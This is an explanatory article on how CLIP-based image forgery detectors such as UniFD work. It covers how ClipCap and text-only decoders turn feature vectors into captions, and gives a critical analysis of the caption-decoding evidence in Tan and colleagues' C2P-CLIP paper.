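# Explaining image forgery detectors by decoding their features into text

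## What does a forgery detector built on CLIP compute?

A forgery detector is a program that scores how likely it is that an AI system generated or altered an image. Many detectors run the image through CLIP, a general-purpose vision model that OpenAI released in 2021, and apply a very simple classifier to the list of numbers CLIP produces. CLIP learned from images paired with captions, so its numbers are connected to words, and researchers have used that connection to describe in plain language what such detectors rely on.

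"Forged" images are those that AI generated entirely or altered, for instance by swapping a face. "Real" images are unaltered photographs or pictures made by people.

### Generators and their traces

Most forged images in this research come from two families of generator. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network learns to classify images as real or generated, while another learns to turn random numbers into images that the first will classify as real. ProGAN, StyleGAN and BigGAN are examples. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps, usually following a text prompt. The latent diffusion model (LDM) normally takes 200 steps. Glide, another diffusion model, takes 100 steps to make an image 64 pixels wide and 27 more to enlarge it to 256.

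Image generators leave faint patterns in their output. *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* (Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues, 2023) attributes the best-known ones to the steps in which a GAN enlarges a small grid of values into a full picture. These patterns repeat, so they appear as sharp peaks in a plot of the image's spatial frequencies.

Early detectors learned such patterns directly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, trained a standard image network on 720,000 images, half real and half from ProGAN, and randomly blurred or compressed some of them. Their network, which later papers call CNN-Spot, also detected forged images from several other GANs, but it did not generalise to diffusion models. Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative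 Models*, tested one version of it on LDM images and the matching real photographs. It labelled 99.61% of the real images correctly, but only 3.05% of the forged ones. They argue that the network had learned to label images "forged" when they contained GAN patterns and "real" when they did not, which made "real" what they call a sink class.

### CLIP and its shared space

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a vector. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million images with their accompanying text from the internet. Training proceeds in batches of N pairs. Write vᵢ for the vector of image i and tⱼ for the vector of caption j, both scaled to length 1, so that the product vᵢ·tⱼ is their cosine similarity: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are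 perpendicular. For image i, the loss that training reduces is

−log [ exp(vᵢ·tᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·tⱼ/τ) ]

where the sum runs over all N captions in the batch and τ is a learned number that controls how much small differences in similarity count. The loss is low only if the image's own caption scores well above all the others. A mirror-image term does the same for each caption against all the images. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so the right caption had 32,767 rivals.

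This training produces a shared space for images and text, where we can measure how close an image is to any phrase. Nothing in the loss concerns forgery, so if a photo of a cat and a ProGAN image of a cat had the same caption, the loss would pull both towards the same text vector.

CLIP's vectors retain some information about how an image was processed, although one would expect them to record mostly semantic content, meaning what the image depicts, and to discard traces of how it came about. In an appendix to the CLIP paper, Radford and colleagues describe searching for duplicate images with CLIP's similarity scores. As expected, different footballs, or different flowers of one species, came out as almost identical. But two copies of the same picture of fur or stripes could get a surprisingly low similarity if different algorithms had resized them.

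### Two vectors, one of them comparable with text

Most of these detectors use the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, whose image encoder ends with a vector h of 1,024 numbers. CLIP then multiplies h by a learned matrix P, with 768 rows and 1,024 columns, to get the vector v = Ph, which is scaled to length 1 when the aim is to compare it with text. The two vectors are easy to confuse, but only v can be compared directly with a sentence, because training aligned it with the text encoder's output, which also has 768 numbers. The vector h has too many numbers for that comparison, and its coordinates have no counterpart in the text vectors.

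Because of its shape, the matrix that maps h to v sends at least 256 independent directions to zero, so v lacks whatever h records along them. Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026), in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, run their main detector on h because the projection may discard evidence of forgery, and they train a separate classifier on v for comparisons with text. Cozzolino and colleagues also found that features from the next-to-last layer almost always worked better than those from the last. If a detector runs on h, comparing words with v describes a related classifier, and somebody has to check how closely the two agree.

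### The linear detector

The classifier on top of CLIP is about as simple as a classifier can be:

logit = w·v + b = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₇₆₈v₇₆₈ + b

Here v is the image feature, the vector CLIP's encoder produces for one image. The vector w holds one learned weight for each coordinate of v, and b is a learned constant. The sum is the logit, the detector's raw score. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−logit)) turns the logit into a probability that the image is forged, so a logit of 0 means 50%, the usual threshold. Training adjusts w and b to raise the logits of forged images and lower those of real ones. A detector on h has the same form with 1,024 weights.

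A set of 769 numbers defines the detector completely, but the coordinates have no labels. We can know that w₂₁₂ is large and positive without knowing what in a photograph would raise v₂₁₂.

### UniFD

The approach goes back to Ojha and colleagues, whose detector later papers call UniFD. They froze CLIP, trained a single linear layer on v with the same ProGAN and real images that CNN-Spot had used, and tested it on 19 sets of images. The sets came from 15 generators, since LDM and Glide each appeared in three settings, and one of the 15 was ProGAN itself. Mean accuracy was 81.38%, against 69.58% for CNN-Spot. The mean hides a good deal of variation:

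| Test images | CNN-Spot, accuracy (%) | UniFD, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ProGAN (the training generator) | 99.99 | 100.0 |
| StyleGAN | 85.7 | 82.0 |
| LDM, 200 steps | 54.03 | 94.19 |
| DALL-E mini | 55.58 | 86.78 |
| Swapped faces | 53.47 | 66.6 |
| CRN (builds images from coarse to fine) | 86.31 | 59.5 |
| Mean of all 19 sets | 69.58 | 81.38 |

These figures are now history. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) reports 97.3% on the same benchmark, again after training on ProGAN alone.

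The result surprised people because nobody had trained CLIP to spot forgeries. When Ojha and colleagues retrained its image encoder to do so on the ProGAN task, mean accuracy fell to 60.57%. A method with no trained classifier, which gives an image the label of its nearest neighbours among the training features, reached 84.25%. Transfer also worked in the other direction. A linear layer trained on LDM images separated GAN images from real ones almost perfectly.

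The sink-class argument explains part of this. A frozen encoder cannot reshape its features around ProGAN's patterns, so the classifier can only use the general differences that CLIP's features already capture. The argument does not identify those differences. Ojha and colleagues left open what GAN and diffusion images have in common, and Cozzolino and colleagues left to future work which forensic features their CLIP detector uses. Tan, Tao and colleagues (2024) took up the problem in *C2P-CLIP* by decoding a detector's features into captions.

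### Scores that ignore the threshold

Accuracy depends on the threshold, and a threshold that works well for one generator may work badly for another. Researchers therefore also report two measures that depend only on how the scores rank the images. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen forged image scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Average precision (AP) is computed by ranking the images from highest score to lowest, finding the share of forged images among those ranked at or above each forged image, and averaging these shares. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5 and an AP of about the share of forged images in the set. Both measures reach 1 when every forged image ranks above every real one.

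On CRN, UniFD's accuracy was 59.5%, not much better than guessing, but its AP was 0.967. The detector ranked nearly all the forged images above the real ones, but its threshold was in the wrong place. Its mean AP over all 19 sets was 0.934, against 0.836 for CNN-Spot. The ranking is more useful than the accuracy for explaining a detector, because it reflects the direction of w and is unaffected by b.

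### Contained, used, and different in the dataset

Suppose a decoding method, applied to a forged image, returns the words "a blurry photo of a cat". The words might mean that the image feature contains information about blur and cats, or that the classifier uses that information. They might also reflect the dataset, if its forged images happen to be blurrier than its real ones or to show more cats. People use decoding to try to answer all three questions, but evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others.

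Researchers who study language models know that a model can contain information without using it. They usually look for information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal vectors. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that a successful probe shows that the vectors correlate with the property, but not whether the model uses the property to make its predictions. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a simple example. A network receives three numbers i, j and k, computes i + j, i + j + k and k as intermediate values, and outputs only i + j + k. A probe can read k perfectly from the third intermediate value, yet changing that value has no effect on the output.

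The same thing happens in full-sized models. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) examined BERT, a language model that predicts words. A probe trained on BERT's vectors was about 85% accurate at detecting whether a word began a phrase. When they erased that information, BERT's accuracy at predicting words stayed at 94%. Erasing information about parts of speech, such as noun or verb, cut it to 62%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still describes such erasure as a way to test whether information affects a model's behaviour.

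For a linear detector, we can state this difference exactly. Suppose a direction u of length 1 in the feature space stands for some property. Moving the image feature a distance a along u changes the logit by a(w·u). If w·u is zero, the detector does not use the property at all, however plainly the feature records it. Since v has 768 coordinates, an image can change along 767 independent directions without affecting its score, and a caption decoded from v may draw on all of them. In practice, the direction for "cat" will rarely be exactly perpendicular to w, so the detector will usually use it to some degree. The hard part is finding a u that stands for cats and nothing else.

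A detector may also come to associate low-level image properties with the label if they are unevenly distributed between the real and generated images in its training set. *BIAS-ID* (2026) calls such properties transformation bias. File format is a common example. In the data behind *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), the real images were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. Converting the generated images to WebP weakened the shortcut but did not remove it. Content and image size can also differ between the two sets.

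Training could have taught the detector to use a difference like this, but it may not have. CLIP's features might not register the difference, or w might give it almost no weight. When a set of named photographic qualities predicts which images are forged, Willi and colleagues conclude only that the named qualities are predictive, and don't claim that the detector uses them. A faithful description states what drives the detector's score, which may have nothing to do with forgery. For example, "This detector responds to JPEG compression" could be true and also be a good reason to stop using the detector.

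People who act on a detector's output mostly need to know what the detector uses. For example, a court told that a photograph received a high score needs to know what in that photograph raised the score. If it was recompression, a genuine picture sent through a messaging app could have scored just as high. A list of the ways forged and real training images differ wouldn't be enough, because it describes other pictures, and a caption of what the feature contains may only repeat what everyone can already see.

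A newsroom has the same problem on a larger scale, since most of what it checks has passed through a social network. Cozzolino and colleagues tested UniFD on real and forged images downloaded from X, and its mean AUROC was 0.465, slightly worse than chance. The platform's processing could have caused this, as could the generators, which were all newer than the detector's training data. An editor who knew what the classifier uses could better judge the cause and decide when to ignore the score.

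Developers need to know what a detector computes to decide what to repair. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) showed that detectors trained on GenImage, a widely used collection of real and generated pictures, had learned from differences in JPEG compression and image size. These detectors were ordinary image networks without CLIP. Removing those differences from the data improved two of the detectors by more than 11 percentage points on images from generators outside their training set.

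## How does a captioning model turn a feature vector into a sentence?

The vector v that a linear detector multiplies by its weights can also serve as input to a captioning model. Tan and colleagues used ClipCap (Mokady, Hertz and Bermano, 2021), which joins CLIP's image encoder to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word.

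### From vector to sentence

GPT-2 can't take v as input directly. It works on word embeddings, learned vectors that stand for the tokens of a text. ClipCap therefore adds a mapping network F, which converts v into k vectors of the same size as a word embedding:

p₁, …, pₖ = F(v)

Together these vectors form the prefix. They take the place of the embeddings of a text's opening words, and GPT-2 continues from there. With the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP and the smallest GPT-2, v has 512 numbers and each prefix vector has 768. Mokady and colleagues set k to 10 in their main experiments.

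Training requires images with captions. For an image whose caption consists of the tokens c₁, …, c_ℓ, the loss is

L = −Σⱼ log p(cⱼ | p₁, …, pₖ, c₁, …, cⱼ₋₁)

and training reduces the total over all image–caption pairs. This is the usual cross-entropy loss of a language model, with the prefix as extra context. A token to which GPT-2 gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss is low only if the prefix makes the words of the caption easy to predict.

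CLIP stays frozen in both variants of the model, because adjusting it did not improve the captions. In the first variant, training adjusts F and GPT-2 together, and F can be a small network with a single hidden layer. In the second, GPT-2 also stays frozen and training adjusts only F, which then has to be a more powerful network (a transformer, the same type as GPT-2).

Which variant does better depends on the dataset. CIDEr, the standard measure of caption quality, compares the phrases in a caption with those in human captions of the same image and gives rarer phrases more weight. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with five human captions each, the frozen variant scored 113.1 and the fine-tuned one 108.4. On Conceptual Captions, three million images with text from the web, the fine-tuned variant did better, scoring 87.3 against 71.8.

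One COCO test photograph has the human caption "A man with a red helmet on a small moped on a dirt road". CLIP turns the photograph into v, and F turns v into the prefix. GPT-2 then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks "a", appends it to the prefix, and runs GPT-2 again to get "man", and so on. The program can take the most probable token each time, or keep several partial sentences and choose among them at the end. The fine-tuned variant produced "a man riding a motorcycle on a dirt road", and the frozen one produced "a man is riding a motorbike on a dirt road".

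Both sentences are good captions, but both omit the helmet, and we can't tell why from the captions alone. CLIP may not have recorded the helmet in v, F may have discarded it, or GPT-2 may have assigned a higher probability to a sentence without it. Mokady and colleagues attribute a similar omission, of a bicycle next to a train, to CLIP, but a word missing from a caption is weak evidence that the object is missing from the vector.

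ClipCap also interprets the prefix by finding the vocabulary token closest to each of its vectors. With a fine-tuned GPT-2, this gave some relevant words, such as "motorcycle". With a frozen GPT-2, the result was essentially unreadable, and many of the prefix vectors were shared across different images. The paper attributes this to the prefix also having to make the frozen model write captions.

### Habits learned from captions

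GPT-2's next-token probabilities add up to 1 whatever the prefix, so there is always a token to pick, and ClipCap has no way to return "no description". Its grammar comes from GPT-2's earlier training on ordinary text and from the training captions, so a well-formed sentence is not evidence that the sentence reflects what v encodes.

The loss also determines which information F passes to GPT-2. Suppose v records that the image was heavily compressed. If the training captions never mention compression, and it doesn't correlate with anything they do mention, then passing this information on won't make any caption easier to predict, so F can discard it. Captions written for photographs name people, objects and places, and rarely mention compression, sensor noise or the repeating patterns that a GAN leaves. Even if a detector relied on compression alone, the captions decoded from its image features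 would still describe what the image shows, such as a motorcycle.

Some wording patterns in captions are specific to the training dataset. The compilers of Conceptual Captions replaced names with general terms, so ClipCap captioned one photograph "A politician receives a gift from politician." It captioned a picture of a bedroom "The property is on the market for £ 1", which Mokady and colleagues attribute to property advertisements in the training data. If that caption came from a detector's features, a reader might look for a connection between house prices and forgery that doesn't exist.

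Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022) examined ClipCap's language more systematically in *Communication breakdown*. They took 1,872 video frames, each with nine very similar frames from the same scene, and captioned them with a ClipCap trained on COCO. ClipCap's captions averaged 11.4 tokens, compared with 23.2 for human captions, and their typical words were "people", "woman", "table" and "food". Some of the difference arises because the human writers had seen the nine other frames and were trying to single out the right one.

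They then asked people to pick the right frame out of ten from ClipCap's caption, and gave a CLIP-based retrieval program the same task. People succeeded 12.8% of the time, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, while the program succeeded 50% of the time. The 50% is artificial, because the items were selected so that the program was right on exactly half of them, but it also reached 27.9% on the full set. The captions evidently carried information about the image that people could not get from reading the English.

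Small changes in the input also changed the captions. In 678 cases the target frames came from the same scene and were adjacent or one frame apart, and in 93.7% of these ClipCap produced at least two different captions. One of the captions was "A person holding a water bottle with a dog in it." So if altering a feature vector changes the caption, the decoder has responded to the alteration, but the new words may not describe it.

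### The gap between image and text vectors

ClipCap learns from image vectors. Since CLIP places captions in the same space, one could instead train a decoder on text alone, by teaching it to recover a caption from the caption's vector, and then give it image vectors. This would take fewer resources and let researchers choose the decoder's vocabulary by choosing the training text. However, an image and its caption have noticeably different vectors, so a decoder trained this way may not work well on images.

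*Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) computed CLIP's vectors for 5,000 COCO images and their captions. The image vectors and text vectors lay in completely separate regions. Their averages were 0.82 apart, which is large given that every vector has length 1. The paper calls this separation the modality gap.

"Mind the Gap" traces the gap between CLIP's image and text vectors to the encoders' state before training. An encoder with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone of directions, and two encoders with different random weights have different cones. Training widens the cones without merging them. Even in trained CLIP, pairs of image vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.47, whereas random directions would average about 0.

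CLIP's loss explains why training leaves the gap open. Suppose we add the same vector c to every caption vector. In the loss for image i, each product vᵢ·tⱼ becomes vᵢ·tⱼ + vᵢ·c. The extra term is the same for every caption, so it cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. In the loss for caption i, which compares that caption with every image j, the extra term is vⱼ·c. This cancels too if c is perpendicular to the differences between image vectors, because vⱼ·c is then the same for every image. Apart from the effect of scaling vectors back to length 1, a gap of this kind therefore doesn't change the loss.

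Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt*, found that CLIP's gap has roughly this form. For an image vector v and the vector t of its caption,

v − t = c + ε

where c is nearly the same for all pairs and ε is random scatter. When they averaged v − t over groups of 100 COCO pairs, its length was 0.83, with a standard deviation of only 0.01 between groups.

The cause of the modality gap is still in dispute. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes a simulation where a gap remained after training even without separate cones or the other suspected causes, and concludes that contrastive training itself produces the gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists further candidates, including insufficient training and mismatched pairs. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) studies cases where narrowing the gap does not improve CLIP's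 classification of images. For a decoder trained on text, however, the gap is clearly harmful, whatever its cause.

### Decoders trained on text alone

Zhang and colleagues measured the harm with ClipCap. They trained it only on COCO captions, then gave it image vectors. They tried two corrections, separately and together. The first subtracts the average text vector during training and the average image vector during use, which removes c. The second adds random noise to the text vectors during training.

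| Correction | CIDEr on COCO |
|---|---|
| None | 13.0 |
| Subtract the averages | 25.2 |
| Add noise in training | 87.6 |
| Both | 93.3 |

Removing c alone helped surprisingly little. A likely reason is that a decoder trained on exact text vectors learns to depend on their fine detail, which the scatter ε destroys in image vectors.

The noise method comes from Nukrai, Mokady and Globerson (2022), in *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning using Noise-Injected CLIP*, whose decoder is called CapDec. For each caption T with vector t, they add a random vector n and train the decoder C to recover the caption anyway, minimising the sum over all captions of

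ℓ(C(t + n), T)

where ℓ is the same cross-entropy loss as before. To choose the size of the noise, they measured how far apart the vectors of five captions of the same image lie, using only 15 images. CapDec scored 91.8 on COCO. Adding noise to ClipCap's image vectors during ordinary training brought no improvement, which suggests that the noise helps specifically with the gap.

CapDec trains its decoder to give the same caption for all vectors in a neighbourhood. This is desirable in a captioner but a drawback for someone studying forgeries, because a forgery trace that shifts the vector only slightly would leave the caption unchanged.

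DeCap, from Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *DeCap*, moves the image vector instead. It stores the vectors m₁, …, m_N of all its training captions and replaces v with a weighted average of them:

v_proj = Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(mᵢ·v/τ) / Σₖ exp(mₖ·v/τ)

With τ = 1/100, a caption whose similarity to the image is 0.01 higher gets about 2.7 times the weight. The program scales the weighted average of the caption vectors to length 1 and decodes it. Decoding the raw image vector scored 25.7 on COCO, compared with 62.9 for the nearest caption vector and 91.2 for the weighted average.

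DeCap can only pass on what its stored captions express. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the result is a blend of caption vectors, and anything in v that such a blend can't reproduce is lost before decoding. The choice of stored captions matters a great deal. When Li and colleagues trained the decoder on captions from another dataset, Flickr30K, it scored 44.4 on COCO. Replacing the stored captions with COCO's raised the score to 63.1, with the same decoder and images.

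Later methods model the gap more closely. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Text Data-Centric Image Captioning with Interactive Prompts*, observed that the gap varies across coordinates and that the coordinates are correlated. Noise with the same correlations gave a CIDEr of 106.7, against 89.5 for independent noise, although they used 1% of COCO's image–caption pairs to estimate the correlations. Fonseca, Martins and Rocha (2025), in *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction*, gave GPT-2 both the vector and similar captions from a store of 16 million. Their score was 79.3 without a correction for the gap and 103.4 when they matched the average and spread of each coordinate. A larger GPT-2 raised it to 108.3, close to ClipCap's 113.1, though their image encoder was newer than ClipCap's.

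### Vectors unlike the training data

An image vector is one example of an unfamiliar input for a decoder trained on text. Zhang and colleagues tested this case and examined the captions as well as the scores. Subtracting the averages made the captions much more natural and fluent, but only adding noise made them accurate. A large displacement from the training vectors can therefore damage the grammar, which at least alerts the reader, while a smaller one may leave a fluent sentence that has little to do with the picture, as the score of 25.2 indicates.

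*A Baseline for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples in Image Captioning* (Shalev, Shalev and Keshet, 2022) reports a broader test of six captioning models that did not use CLIP. The test images included objects absent from the training data, cartoons, pure random noise, and familiar photographs degraded by JPEG compression or salt-and-pepper noise. In the paper's examples, the models produced natural, vivid sentences that were only loosely related to the image, even when it contained nothing but noise.

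A low caption probability was a useful warning sign in these experiments. The probability that the model assigned to its own caption tended to be lower for unfamiliar images, mainly because of the nouns, verbs and adjectives. ClipCap computes the same probabilities, so anyone who decodes a detector's features could report this figure next to each caption. The experiments did not test whether it works as well for altered feature vectors as for unfamiliar images.

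Captioners also invent objects when describing ordinary photographs. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, found that the models that invented the most objects tended to make errors driven by language priors, meaning which words usually go together. The models that scored best on standard measures such as CIDEr did not always invent the fewest objects, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the objects in a caption are in the photograph.

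Tan and colleagues multiply each coordinate of v by a detector's weight, which can produce stranger inputs than any of these. The result need not resemble the vector of any image, and it may lie well outside the narrow cone of vectors ClipCap learned from. Readers may have trouble noticing the resulting errors. Shalev and colleagues cite research in which blind and visually impaired people trusted incorrect captions and filled in details to make sense of them. Sighted readers can't check the caption of a reweighted vector against a picture either, because there isn't one.

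## What did captions decoded from a detector's features show?

UniFD was trained only on ProGAN images, yet it detects forgeries from many other generators. To find out why, Tan and colleagues multiplied its image features by its weights and used ClipCap to turn the results into captions. As far as they knew, they were the first to approach the question this way. The captions had no visible connection with the images. Tan and colleagues concluded that CLIP detects forgeries by matching similar concepts and not by telling real from fake, but the result is harder to interpret than it looks.

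### The detection feature

Tan and colleagues call the vector they decode the detection feature, and define it in the notation of PyTorch, a software library for neural networks:

v * fc.weight + fc.bias

Here fc is UniFD's linear layer, so fc.weight is w and fc.bias is b. In PyTorch, the asterisk multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and adding a single number to a vector adds it to every coordinate. If we write d for the detection feature, then

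dᵢ = wᵢvᵢ + b

for each of the 768 coordinates. The detection feature contains the separate terms of the logit's sum, but with b added to each of them instead of once. It has as many numbers as v, so it fits where ClipCap expects v. The logit would not fit, because it is a single number.

Tan and colleagues decoded d as well as v because they wanted to describe only the information that contributes to the classification. This is reasonable because the product wᵢvᵢ is exactly what coordinate i contributes to the logit, so a coordinate with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing, whatever the image shows.

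Neither the published paper nor the earlier preprint names the ClipCap checkpoint or its training captions, or mentions rescaling d before decoding. ClipCap's standard training recipes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *CLIP prefix caption*, use features from CLIP's ViT-B/32 or from a ResNet, an older type of image network. UniFD's ViT-L/14 features have 768 numbers, which don't fit a ClipCap built for ViT-B/32's 512, so the experiment presumably used one trained on ViT-L/14 features. It may have been trained on COCO, whose captions are similar in style, but that is only a guess. Another checkpoint might well have produced different sentences.

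### Two images and eighteen cluster centres

Tan and colleagues show the method on two images:

| Image | Caption from v | Caption from d |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | "A cat laying on top of a wooden table" | "A picture of a street with a lot of different things" |
| Car | "A green car parked in a parking lot" | "A picture of a room with a lot of things on the floor" |

They take the change to mean that the detection feature no longer captures semantic content, such as the presence of a cat. They also point out that the new captions contain no notion of true or false.

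They then examined groups of images from the StyleGAN test set, which shows bedrooms, cars and cats. They plotted the detection features with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto two dimensions while keeping close neighbours together. They also divided each subset into three clusters with k-means, which repeatedly assigns every point to the nearest of three centres and then moves each centre to the average of its points. Decoding the centres gave 18 captions, which fits three centres for the real images and three for the forged images of each subject.

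None of the 18 captions mentions a cat, a bed or a car. Twelve mention a person, although none of the three subjects is a person, and eight mention a room. The caption "A woman is sitting on a couch in a room" was produced for two different centres, as were one about a person in a cluttered room and one about a red traffic light. One centre produced the same caption as the cat image.

### Counting words

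Tan and colleagues also analyzed many captions together. They decoded the detection features of real and forged images and charted the 15 most frequent words for three datasets. The detector was trained on images from one of these, ProGAN, but not on the other two, StyleGAN's bedrooms and StyleGAN's cats.

Some of the words whose frequency differed between real and forged ProGAN images also appeared in the StyleGAN captions. One example is "women", whose frequency varied substantially between the ProGAN chart and the StyleGAN cat chart. The researchers infer that the detector generalises by matching similar concepts, or groups of concepts. On this account, the linear layer learns during training to associate certain concepts with forged images. Images from a new generator that contain the same concepts also get high scores, without CLIP needing to represent forgery as such.

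Tan and colleagues make a stronger claim in their preprint than in the published paper. In the preprint, they write that CLIP "does not comprehend" real and fake, and they present the t-SNE plot, the cluster captions and the word counts as validation of their hypothesis. The version published in April 2025, in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI, omits that remark and describes the hypothesis as an inference. Its conclusion still contrasts matching concepts with discerning true and false. Tan and colleagues then used this conclusion to design a new detector, C2P-CLIP, by retraining CLIP's image encoder on captions with fixed words such as "Deepfake" or "Camera" added.

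They acknowledge that counting words gives incomplete information because it ignores the rest of each caption. Analysing whole captions might have made the vagueness and repetition more obvious, but it wouldn't have helped answer the more basic question of whether a caption of d describes the detector at all.

### Multiplying by the weights removes nothing

The algebra in the rest of this section is this reference's own analysis. It starts with the claim that the detection feature no longer captures the cat.

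If no weight is zero, we can solve the definition of d for v:

vᵢ = (dᵢ − b)/wᵢ

Anyone who has the detector can therefore recover the original image feature exactly. Here is an invented example with three coordinates and b = 0.1:

| Coordinate | vᵢ | wᵢ | wᵢvᵢ | dᵢ | (dᵢ − b)/wᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.7 | 0.5 | −0.35 | −0.25 | −0.7 |

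The logit is 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.25, so this detector would label the image forged. The last column matches the first column of values exactly, so nothing is lost. But v and d point in quite different directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.44.

The information about the cat also stays as easy to extract as before. Suppose a linear classifier recognises cats from v, using weights uᵢ and a constant c. A classifier on d with weights uᵢ/wᵢ and constant c − bΣᵢ(uᵢ/wᵢ) gives every image the same score, so it recognises the same cats.

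We could get the original caption back by slightly modifying ClipCap. Its mapping network begins by multiplying the input by a matrix and adding constants. If we divided each column of that matrix by the corresponding wᵢ and adjusted the constants to cancel b, ClipCap would caption the cat image's detection feature "A cat laying on top of a wooden table". Since the same vector can produce a caption about a cat or a street depending on the decoder, the street caption can't show that the detection feature has lost the information about the cat.

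The formula cannot recover a coordinate of v if its weight wᵢ is exactly zero, because dᵢ then equals b for every image. Ordinary training rarely produces exact zeros, and losing a few of the 768 coordinates would probably not erase something as prominent as a cat. If a weight is very small, the formula still recovers the coordinate, but it varies so little in d that a decoder might not respond to it.

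The second qualification allows a weaker version of the claim, in which the cat is still in d but fainter. That could be true, but the captions don't test it. Suppose a detector has b = 0 and weights that are all either 1 or −1, in no particular pattern. Multiplying by these weights reverses some signs but doesn't shrink any coordinate, so nothing becomes fainter. ClipCap would still receive a vector pointing in a different direction, and the caption could easily change from a cat to a street.

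Removing information from a vector requires an irreversible operation, such as the projection that *NS-Net* (2025) describes. Its detector computes CLIP's text features for prompts describing the images and finds their null space, the set of directions perpendicular to all of them. It then projects each image feature onto the null space, which sets the components along the text features to zero, so they cannot be recovered from the result. A caption decoded after this projection would at least come from a vector that had lost information.

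### The score is a sum, and the caption isn't

The detector computes its score by adding up the products, but ClipCap doesn't perform that addition, so it could write unrelated captions for two images that the detector scores identically. In the example above, the image feature (0.5, 0.5, −0.7) had a logit of 0.25. The image feature (0, 0, 0.3) has the same logit, because 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.25, but its detection feature is (0.1, 0.1, 0.25), which is very different from the first image's (1.1, −0.4, −0.25).

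A vector containing only what the detector uses would look very different from d. We can split any image feature v into a part that points along w and a part perpendicular to w. The perpendicular part has no effect on the logit. The part along w is

(w·v / w·w) w

which in the example is roughly (0.057, −0.029, 0.014). For every image, this part lies on the same line through the origin, and only its length and sign vary. If we decoded it after scaling it to length 1, we would get just two captions, one for w and one for −w. The captions of the 18 cluster centres include 15 different sentences, so most of the variation between them has to come from something other than the score.

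The detection feature also depends on a choice of axes that makes no difference to the detector. CLIP's loss involves only products of image vectors with text vectors, which stay the same if we rotate all the vectors together. If we also rotate the detector's weights and adapt ClipCap to match, every logit and every ordinary caption stays the same, but the detection features change by more than a rotation. For example, in two dimensions with b = 0, if v = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), the logit is 0 and the detection feature is (0, 0). After a rotation by 45 degrees, v is (0.71, 0.71) and w is (−0.71, 0.71). The logit is still 0, but the detection feature is now (−0.5, 0.5), whereas rotating the old feature would have left it at (0, 0). A caption of the detection feature may therefore partly reflect which axes CLIP happened to end up with.

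### An unfamiliar vector and a stock sentence

The most likely reason the captions changed is that d doesn't resemble the vectors ClipCap was trained on. ClipCap treats each coordinate as part of a position in CLIP's space, but in d each coordinate is a contribution to a score. For example, if vᵢ is 0.5 and wᵢ is −1, the contribution is −0.5, and ClipCap processes it as if it came from an image whose coordinate i was −0.5.

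We can estimate the similarity between d and v by assuming that b is small, that the coordinates of v are similar in size, and that the weights are as often positive as negative and unrelated to the sizes of those coordinates. The cosine similarity would then typically be about 1/√768, or 0.04, above or below zero. Two unrelated images have an average similarity of 0.47 in the trained CLIP model that Liang and colleagues examined. On these assumptions, the cat's detection feature would be much further from the cat's image feature than the image feature of a street photograph would be. UniFD's actual weights may not meet the assumptions, and Tan and colleagues don't report the similarity, though it would be easy to compute.

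The figure of 0.47 also suggests why so many captions came out alike. For vectors of length 1, the average similarity between pairs is about the squared length of their mean, so the mean image vector has a length of about 0.69. Call it m. Then

dᵢ = (wᵢmᵢ + b) + wᵢ(vᵢ − mᵢ)

and the first part is the same for every image. All the detection features therefore share a large component, which may lie in a region where ClipCap has learned nothing useful. Under those conditions we would expect vague sentences with a lot of repetition, and "a picture of a street with a lot of different things" would suit almost any busy photograph.

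The vivid captions that Shalev and colleagues got from pure noise fit this explanation. The captions of the cluster centres have a further problem, because a k-means centre is an average of many detection features and so may not correspond to any image.

The 18 captions aren't all the same. One describes a woman in front of "dappled water" and another a hand on a phone, so ClipCap did respond to differences between the centres. But Dessì and colleagues found with adjacent video frames that ClipCap's wording can change for reasons that the new words don't describe. The obvious comparison would be to decode the same images with randomly chosen weights. If those captions were just as vague and just as dominated by rooms, streets and women, we could learn nothing about UniFD from the original 18.

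### What the word counts could reflect

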